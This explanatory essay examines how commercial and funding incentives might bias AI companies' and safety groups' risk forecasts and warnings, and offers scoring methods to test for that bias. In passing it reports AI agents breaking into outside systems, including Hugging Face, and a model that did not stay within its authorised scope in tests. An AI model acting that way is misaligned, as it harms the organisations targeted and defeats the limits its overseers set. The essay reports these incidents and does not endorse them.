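# How incentives shape the risk forecasts and incident warnings of AI safety organisations, and how to test for bias

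## What counts as a warning, and what counts as bias

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and a fairly small number of institutes and charities that study it, report accidents and publish estimates of how dangerous the technology is and may become. Legislators, investors and the public rely heavily on these accounts because the companies have supplied most of the public detail about the risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Each of these organisations stands to gain or lose by what it publishes, and this became the subject of a loud public dispute in September and October 2026.

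On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He wrote on X that those who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces both men's posts. Critics responded within days. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue machines generate press and impress investors. The communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate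 Plot*, replied that researchers with no tie to the big companies worry just as much, and that company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote.

The two sides disagree less about sincerity than the headlines suggest. Richard Seymour, who argued that the warnings are marketing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio thinks the talk of doom helps sales "intentional or not", so Alexander's good evidence of sincerity does not refute his point. Likewise, proof that warnings raise share prices would not make the warnings false.

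To judge which side is right, someone who has to act on a warning needs to know whether the people who issued it publish what they believe, how often their predictions come true, and which people or findings never reached the public.

### Who warns, and in what form

Here, an *issuer* is the organisation or team that publishes a forecast, warning or incident report. A *warning* is a public statement meant to make others guard against a harm, whether or not it includes a number. The same questions apply to individuals who issue warnings, such as Coxon.

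Developers' safety teams, like Hubinger's, see unreleased models and are paid by the company that makes them. Outside evaluators test models or check a developer's claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) matters most in this dispute. It is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that takes no money from AI companies but needs their permission to look inside, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, test models for a state. Other non-profits argue for a position. Aaron Scher of one such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Forecasting groups try to predict what will happen and when. One of them,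 the AI Futures Project, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

What these issuers publish comes in four forms, and a reader has to handle each differently.

**Probabilities** are often hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes. Sam Altman of OpenAI has put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes much more than extinction. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, sets the two figures side by side, but the two men may disagree about extinction by less than a factor of twelve.

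A **scenario with dates** combines many claims in one story, so its writers can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the consequences, or the reverse.

A **declared risk level** is a verbal rating, such as "low", which nobody can score unless the issuer states what range of probability it covers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend where much is at stake) from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A risk level can also be right while a related judgement is wrong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's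 own early warning threshold.

An **incident report** describes something that has already happened, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It doesn't estimate a probability, so the doubts are about what it leaves out and how long the issuer waited to release it (the *disclosure lag*).

The same person can make different kinds of statements about risk without contradiction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% concerns a future superintelligence, and in the same post he called the risk from present models low. Coxon likewise told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that remark well below the headline.

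### Four ways a record becomes one-sided

If an issuer's warnings lean one way over the years, at least four different things could have caused this, and only one of them involves the issuer saying something it does not believe.

People can sincerely report beliefs that their interests have shaped. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suspects this has happened in the AI industry. He says its leaders cultivated a myth of special genius making uniquely dangerous machines, and now seem to believe it. This is his interpretation of the culture, and he doesn't offer a measurement. Coxon gives a more specific possible example. He says staff at Anthropic think that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. That belief justifies their employer's business, but it could still be true. Searching the company's private messages would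 not show whether interest had shaped the belief, because they would presumably match the public ones.

*Reporting bias* is a systematic gap between what an issuer believes or knows and what it publishes. One example from 2026 shows what to look for, though a single gap does not establish a systematic one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the company's central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was not false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public sentence left out the uncertainty, which made it more reassuring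 than the private version.

*Selection of people or findings.* A record can be one-sided even if every statement in it is sincere, because of who joins an organisation or which findings are released. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators studied internal data, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That may well be the whole reason, but outside readers still cannot tell whether the redacted evidence would strengthen or weaken the finding.

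People also select themselves into AI safety work. Mother Jones describes the safety non-profits as a small world, and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary is unlikely to apply for a job there. Surveys of AI researchers include people outside these organisations, but only those who reply. According to Alexander, over half the respondents in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Smith reads a chart of 800 responses from 2023 as showing that about a third did. The difference could come from researchers changing their minds, the wording of the questions, or a different mix of respondents.

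*An honest choice to warn early.* Coxon says that present models cannot cause extinction, but he raises the alarm now because he expects the decisive period within a year or two and thinks precautions take time. Anyone in his position has an *alarm threshold*, a probability at which warning seems worth it. Suppose someone warns whenever the probability of a disaster reaches 10%, and their probabilities are well calibrated. About nine in ten of the warnings they issue right at that threshold will be false alarms. Someone who believes 1% but says 10% will also raise many false alarms, so counting them is not enough to tell the two people apart. We also need to know what probabilities each person stated and how all their forecasts turned out.

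### Scoring a forecast

That first requires a forecast that can be *resolved*, meaning that people can decide, under rules fixed beforehand, whether the event happened. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of next year "things could be out of control already". No rule can resolve this, because "could" is compatible with every outcome and nobody has agreed what being out of control would look like. A resolvable version might be that by 31 December 2027 a developer will announce that one of its models ran on outside servers for more than a day after staff tried to shut it down. This claim is narrower, but people who otherwise disagree could agree on whether it came true.

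*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated issuer gives a 20% chance will happen. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, unless it is 0% or 100% and wrong, because some events given a 20% chance are expected to happen.

The *Brier score* puts a number on accuracy. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

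$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. Suppose two issuers forecast the same three events for the coming year, and only the first event happens.

| Invented event | Outcome | Issuer A | Squared difference | Issuer B | Squared difference |
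|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into an outside company | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| A developer withdraws a released model | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 |
| An AI system causes a regional power cut | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.097 | | 0.097 |

For A, the squared errors sum to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.29, giving a Brier score of about 0.097. B's sum and score are the same. But A's probabilities add up to 1.3 expected events and B's to 0.7, and one event happened. The *signed error*, forecast minus outcome, therefore averages +0.10 for A (more alarming than events) and −0.10 for B (more reassuring). Squaring removes the sign, so a good Brier score does not rule out a tendency to err in one direction, and a test for bias has to measure direction separately. Three forecasts are far too few for that. If the developer had withdrawn its model, A's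 average would have been −0.23, and A would have looked too reassuring.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 20% and says 20% expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. In general, someone who believes *q* and states *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* = *q*. This gives an issuer a reason to be honest only if somebody keeps the score and the issuer cares about it.

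Hubinger's extinction forecast, which started the dispute, can't be scored this way. It runs to 2036, and if it comes true nobody will be left to record the outcome. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* treats the percentages as late-night bluster from people with no framework for assigning them. The criticism is fair on calibration, because there are no past human extinctions against which to check anyone's 10%. It is much weaker against the same people's nearer-term claims, about next year's models or the pace of research, which can be used to build a track record.

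### What an incentive proves

Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This is a fair reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them, because that standard would disqualify too many witnesses. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic about an AI takeover, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI. Coxon says in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* that he left before any of his shares vested and so had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Big Technology observes that whistleblowers can still look forward to podcasts, book deals and jobs, but adds, correctly, that this does not invalidate what they say.

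Incentives can make a warning less informative. Suppose a reader gives some danger a 10% chance before hearing from an issuer. If the issuer would warn in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 30% of cases where it is not, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the rewards for alarm are so strong that the issuer warns in 90% of cases either way, a warning carries no information and the estimate should stay at 10%. A warning should lower the estimate only if the issuer is more likely to warn when the danger is not real, which is not what critics allege.

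The same calculation applies to reassurance. If a company would call its risk "low" whatever it had found, the statement should not change a reader's estimate of the risk. Several cases from 2026 give reason to check for bias towards reassurance. In February Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, but left open whether the risk level was right. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, blaming misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Coxon himself says that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. If he is right,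 these companies' reporting is biased towards understating risk, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory requires.

Safety researchers outside the companies also err towards calm. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. METR then estimated a factor of about two. That estimate is loose (1.3 would not have surprised the team), so the forecasts were probably, but not certainly, too low. The researchers' supposed interest in alarm would be expected to make their forecasts too high.

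Sometimes an incentive clearly exists but has no visible effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That counts in the company's favour for this one review. It is weaker evidence about reviews under such terms in general, because readers would not see a review that a company had vetoed.

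## Which incentives act on each organisation

Most issuers face several incentives at once, some pushing towards alarm and others towards reassurance. Critics who accuse an issuer of bias usually name only one. An *incentive profile* is a list of all of them, made before anyone uses them to explain a forecast or warning.

### Drawing up an incentive profile

Start from a particular statement rather than from the organisation, because a company can gain by frightening people about AI in general and lose by frightening them about the product it sells. Then ask six questions about the issuer at the time it made the statement:

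1. Who pays it?
2. What does it sell?
3. What rules does it want?
4. Who could sue it, and for what?
5. Whose access or goodwill does it need?
6. What wins it attention?

For each answer, the reviewer asks how the payer, customer or official concerned would have treated the issuer if it had described the danger as twice as great. The reviewer marks the answer "alarm" if the treatment would have been better and "reassurance" if it would have been worse. Some answers deserve both marks. The reviewer also records how much money or time is at stake and which document shows it. Counting the marks is not enough, because one large incentive can outweigh five small ones.

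Anthropic is a good example because it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, which requires a company to publish much of this information. Investors paid $83 a share, above its target range, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders own about a tenth of the company. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Payment gets both marks because investors want to hear that AI will be powerful, but not that a government may block it.

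Selling Claude also gives Anthropic an incentive to raise alarm about AI in general and a disincentive to raise alarm about Claude itself. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* described in 2025 how Amodei has built the brand around safety and transparency. A safety brand is worth more in a dangerous field. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors its own failures to manage safety risks could damage that brand and its business.

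The threat of lawsuits gives companies reasons both to hide risks and to disclose them. Anthropic warned in its filing that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That gives it a reason not to admit that a particular model is dangerous. But shareholders can sue if a company hides a risk from them, and Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use the "risk factors" part of a filing to prevent such suits. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages (roughly 28%) to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, in another large recent filing, used 38 of more than 250 (roughly 15%), according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic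 investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because risk factors can protect a company from lawsuits, they are weak evidence of what the company believes.

Anthropic also needs the goodwill of the American government, which its warnings have put at risk. The company listed investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in public procurement among the possible results of its stance on safety, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain offensive uses of its tools. The need for government goodwill gives Anthropic an incentive to offer reassurance about risks, or at least to stay silent about them.

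The table gives starting guesses for four kinds of issuer. Anyone using it should replace them with what the documents show about the specific issuer.

| | Developer near a share sale | Grant-funded non-profit | Forecasting group | Departing employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors: alarm about AI's power, reassurance about bans and lawsuits | Donors who already worry about AI: alarm | Donors or clients: either, depending on what they believe | Old employer, through shares not yet earned: reassurance. Next employer, if a campaign group: alarm |
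| What it sells | Its own models: reassurance | Research or advocacy on a danger: alarm | Forecasts: accuracy if someone keeps score, otherwise alarm | Perhaps a book or talks: alarm |
| Rules it wants | Duties on rivals: alarm. Freedom to release: reassurance | Stricter law: alarm | Often none | Stricter law: alarm |
| Who could sue | Injured people: reassurance. Shareholders: alarm, in filings | A company it names: reassurance | Hardly anyone | Old employer, over secrets or a promise not to criticise: reassurance |
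| Access or goodwill | Governments and large customers: mostly reassurance | Companies whose models it studies: reassurance | Insiders who share information: either | Former colleagues: reassurance |
| Attention | A model "too dangerous to release": alarm | Striking warnings: alarm | Early and dramatic dates: alarm | An insider's account of danger: alarm |

The developer has strong incentives both to overstate and to understate risk, so knowing that a claim comes from a company doesn't tell a reader which way to correct for bias. A departing employee's incentives change on the day of resignation. Before then, shares in the employer and any promise of silence favour reassurance, and afterwards most of the remaining incentives favour alarm.

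Critics have incentives too. Andrew Ng, who lists several incentives for doomsaying in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, says he strongly supports open-source AI, which some safety laws would burden. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about the policies themselves.

### Three arguments against company warnings

The first argument treats warnings as marketing. It assumes that buyers and investors take danger as a sign of power, and that a company earns more when they think its product is powerful. If so, a company can earn more by warning of danger. Ng attributes to investors the thought that if this technology could destroy the world, it must be worth a lot. Goble (2026) reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry has called the recent warnings "hype and puffery".

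Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, then later released it, and that the only result was more curiosity about the company. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected firms and announced it with a slick video. Olson also cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting a weakness makes an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptics. But she calls Anthropic's evidence about Mythos unsettling, because the model had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems, and she says outsiders can't tell how much the company exaggerated. Her argument supports the claim that warnings can benefit the company that issues them, but further evidence is needed to show that Anthropic warns for that reason or that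 its warning is wrong.

The *distraction* argument is that talk of distant risk protects AI companies. Newspapers and legislators have limited attention, so time spent on extinction is time not spent on present harms, such as plagiarism or water use, which companies would rather not answer for. In an essay, Philip Ball calls apocalyptic fantasies a distraction from AI's real problems, although a distraction need not be deliberate. Olson, however, thinks OpenAI probably wanted to deflect attention from its cash burn, its management troubles and an unflattering magazine profile of Sam Altman.

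In the same column, she observes that company leaders have largely moved on from warning about extinction to warning about lost jobs and cyberattacks. This is a difficulty for the wider argument, because those harms are present or near-term, and a company that wanted to distract legislators from such harms would be unlikely to warn about them. Evidence that coverage of extinction reduces coverage or regulation of other harms would strengthen the distraction argument, but none of these critics offers a measurement of that effect.

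Alexander considers *regulatory capture* the most popular accusation. The term describes an industry gaining control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Accusers argue that fear of AI leads to regulation, which brings fixed costs, such as audits, that a large company absorbs more easily than a small one. They add that the large companies help to write the rules and supply the experts who enforce them, and that these companies' warnings therefore help them to shut out rivals.

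David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, made this charge after Amodei proposed in September that the leading companies slow down together and admit outside evaluators. Sacks called the plan a cartel. In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson sides with Sacks and notes that Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between competitors about how fast each would move, and that such talks might otherwise break antitrust law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar case and adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business.

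People can check the capture argument's predictions against the text of a law. Erickson pointed out that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. He thought this revealing, because the cost of liability grows with the harm a product does and would fall on Anthropic, while the cost of an audit falls hardest on a start-up. In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei argued that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they comply with AI regulations, and he asked for duties only on developers at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out both terms. They resolve much of Erickson's complaint, but not the objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that rules written for companies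 with many lawyers will keep newcomers from ever joining the frontier.

Essays are also weaker evidence than draft laws. A bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices leaked in September. It would have overridden parts of state law, and the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the language. The blogger thezvi found this reply unsatisfactory in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If his reading is right, the bill suggests self-interest, but of a kind that fits the capture argument poorly, because a company that wants weak obstacles to its own releases has reason to make legislators less afraid.

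### What Alexander's replies rule out

Alexander thinks all three arguments are clearly false, and in October 2026 he gave three replies.

Alexander begins with experts who don't work for the big companies. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran and published in 2026. The respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the risk of human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more, and some 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Alexander also cites prominent individuals, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both shared in the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Bengio turned to activism in 2023. Hinton left Google that year to warn about AI and gave a 10% to 50% chance that it would destroy humanity.

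This is good evidence against the idea that the fear exists because companies pay people to express it. Academics with no shares in Anthropic gain nothing when its share price rises. But even sincere respondents may not be representative. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer the survey, a true share of one-third would show up as one-half. The named individuals are weaker evidence still, because Alexander chose them as examples of concern, and Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. Alexander goes further and claims that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm. Establishing that would require comparing both groups' answers to the same question.

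The second reply is that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Alexander points to a 62-page debate from October 2013 between Amodei, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in technology at the time. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories under an international body. Hedley says OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win.

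So Amodei did not invent the danger, or the idea of a joint slowdown, to sell shares in 2026. The 2013 record also undermines David Strom's claim in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the AI safety industry is a creature of Amodei and his associates, because Amodei was arguing with people already in that field eight years before he founded Anthropic. But an old belief doesn't show why someone publicises it at a particular moment. It also doesn't rule out selection among founders: people who think AI will be extraordinarily powerful are more likely to start AI companies, and investors who agree are more likely to fund them. In that case the leaders of AI companies would be unusually worried even if none of them exaggerated.

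Finally, Alexander says the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. Big Technology argued in September that warnings encourage politicians to pause data centres and slow development just when the companies must grow to justify their valuations, and that this could have hurt both companies' plans to sell shares. Some political pressure did follow. Townhall reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a cabinet-level AI agency within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

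Anthropic's shares still closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, WGCU reported, even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. The predicted damage was not visible, although nobody knows what price the company would have fetched without the warnings. The reply also treats each company as a single person who bears every loss and receives every benefit. A staff member can win attention with a warning that costs the employer money, and a company can misjudge the effects of its publicity. The reply does make it unlikely that company leaders carefully planned to maximise profit through fear.

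### When a costly act is evidence

Both sides point to the money or time people have given up as evidence that they probably mean what they say, since talking requires little sacrifice. This reasoning holds only under a condition, which a small model makes exact.

Let *c* be what an act costs the person, *b* what they gain from it in reputation, recruits, customers or favourable laws, and *v* the value that a sincere believer places on making AI safer. A sincere believer acts if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. Someone who only pretends to believe acts if *b* alone is greater than *c*. The act separates the two only when

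$$b < c < b + v$$

If people expect to gain at least as much as they lose by acting, the sincere and the insincere will both act, so an observer can't judge sincerity from the action. The gains and losses that matter are those the person expected when deciding, even if things turned out differently.

**Surrendered shares** often meet the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. His refusal is direct evidence of whether he valued speaking, because the company was in effect offering him money for silence. He had no assurance then of a public career worth that much. Coxon probably also gave up millions in 2026, but in shares he had not yet earned. Townhall points out that he had worked at Anthropic for four months at most. His post drew 165 million views,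 and the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before the post appeared. He had evidently prepared for attention, which makes *b* larger for him than for Kokotajlo, though the attention would have to be worth a great deal to replace a frontier researcher's pay. Both resignations are strong evidence that the men believed what they said, but not that their probabilities were right.

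Anthropic's training delay is harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His newest example is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training its next model, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Small-scale research continued. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since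 mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

Those look like real costs, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) reports that the company's market value increased by around $190 billion, of which the founders' tenth would be roughly $19 billion on paper. A critic could say that the pause brought in many times what it cost.

The share price doesn't show that. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists three other things that improved investor sentiment that day: reports of a coming announcement about encryption, speculation about November's revenue, and the addition of the shares to MSCI's global indices, which obliges some funds to buy them. The essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs built in-house with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell,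 according to Mynavi News. Isolating the effect of the delay would require a day when it was the only news investors received.

Amodei's own account of why responsible conduct spreads gives a better reason for caution. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, that rival companies copied the practices once they heard this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls these forces very strong. If so, *b* is large, and each responsible act is weaker evidence about the motives behind it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that the recruits' praise is partly strategic, since candidates who want a job at Anthropic know which practices to praise. Anthropic had a further reason to look careful in November, when the AI safety community, once its closest ally, was increasingly critical of it (Nolan,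 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks Anthropic's leaders are equally likely to be sincere or pretending. If sincere leaders would have ordered such a delay with a probability of 60% and pretenders with 30%, the delay raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 67%. If pretenders would have done so only 10% of the time, it rises to 86%. The dispute over the delay is about how likely pretenders would have been to order it. Amodei says the company will extend the delay in January if he isn't satisfied with progress. If it does so while its rivals pull ahead, the pretenders' figure should fall.

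OpenAI's **shelved release** of GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that the company took a defect in the model seriously, but weak evidence about what its leaders think of larger dangers. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Losing a flagship product is expensive, but a model that exceeds its instructions can harm customers and bring lawsuits, so a company with no concern about human extinction might also have withheld it.

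Judging a company by a single act also ignores the decisions that went the other way. When Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's leaked bill, questioned what the company stood for, Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, which thezvi reproduces. They include supporting the California safety law SB 53, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's own list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Because both men picked examples that supported their own case, a fairer test would take every decision over a fixed period in which safety and revenue conflicted, and count how often the company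 chose each.

### Do safety researchers need the danger?

Another accusation is that researchers outside the companies have a reason to keep their risk estimates high, because they would lose funding and status if the catastrophe they study turned out to be unlikely. Ng describes how this bias could arise without dishonesty. Someone receives praise for a mild statement about danger, makes a stronger one, and eventually feels obliged to stay consistent with what they have said.

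People in the field usually reply that safety work is a poor way to get rich. Many of them could earn far more building AI than criticising it, and their skills are in demand, so losing a grant would not leave them without work. The shares that Kokotajlo and Coxon risked show the size of the difference. This is a good answer to the suggestion that people take up safety research for the money. It is less convincing about the incentives that arise later, when a person's friends, reputation and specialised knowledge are all tied to the field. It also applies better to engineers than to campaigners and policy staff, who may have no well-paid offer from an AI company.

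The accusation that safety researchers inflate danger to keep their jobs could also be made against people who study nuclear war or climate change, and by the same reasoning AI developers could play down danger to keep theirs. Selection can keep doubters out of safety research, but it can also draw worried people out of general forecasting, which would lower the average risk estimate among the remaining forecasters. A gap between safety researchers' and general forecasters' estimates therefore doesn't show which group is biased.

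A non-profit's incentives depend on its donors' financial interests as well as their beliefs. Townhall reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. Townhall also says that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. His foundation gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022. The American Conservative reports similar connections between Anthropic and part of METR's funding.

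These connections are worth recording, but they don't all push towards alarm. A donor who fears AI and owns part of Anthropic may welcome warnings about the industry but be less pleased by an attack on Anthropic. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the AI safety community, complains that the community was long unwilling to criticise the companies at all. If that was bias, it was towards reassurance about particular firms. Members of the movement then attacked Anthropic's draft bill in September and its wider conduct in November, which one wouldn't expect if, as the critics say, Anthropic controlled the movement.

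### Reasons to understate a danger

Yampolskiy (2021) described the opposite conflict of interest in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He argued that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. They have reason to fear that any concession will lead to extra safety costs, slower progress or a ban, and their employers also worry about lawsuits and lost profits. He compared them to tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He gave no example of an AI company concealing a comparable finding, so the comparison establishes only a motive.

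By November 2026 the motive to play down accidents was much stronger. According to Mint, Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident could bring public anger and stricter regulation and hurt its business, even if another company's model caused the harm. A developer therefore has an incentive to play down its rivals' accidents as well as its own. This is hard to reconcile with the capture argument, which implies that a developer should welcome a rival's disaster.

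Release dates create a different pressure, because a company may change its safety standard instead of its assessment of a model. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale before it reached the third, including the evaluations that would give warning of the fourth. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without having published those evaluations. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* uncovered the change. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that the current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. The company did not misstate the model's risk in this episode, but a reader who checked only whether it had followed its current policy would have missed that the policy had become easier to follow.

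The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* uses the history of oil companies to show how public concern and private resistance can coexist. The companies first backed efforts to play down climate change, then began repeating scientists' warnings once policymakers took those warnings seriously. They endorsed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to impose, while still lobbying against laws they disliked. The parallel suggests giving more weight to measures that bind an AI company itself, on a stated date, than to its support for measures that may never pass.

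On that test, Anthropic's record in November is mixed. Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait. It could sincerely favour the longer wait and still choose the shorter one, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would make them all wait.

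## How a reward for alarm changes a stated probability

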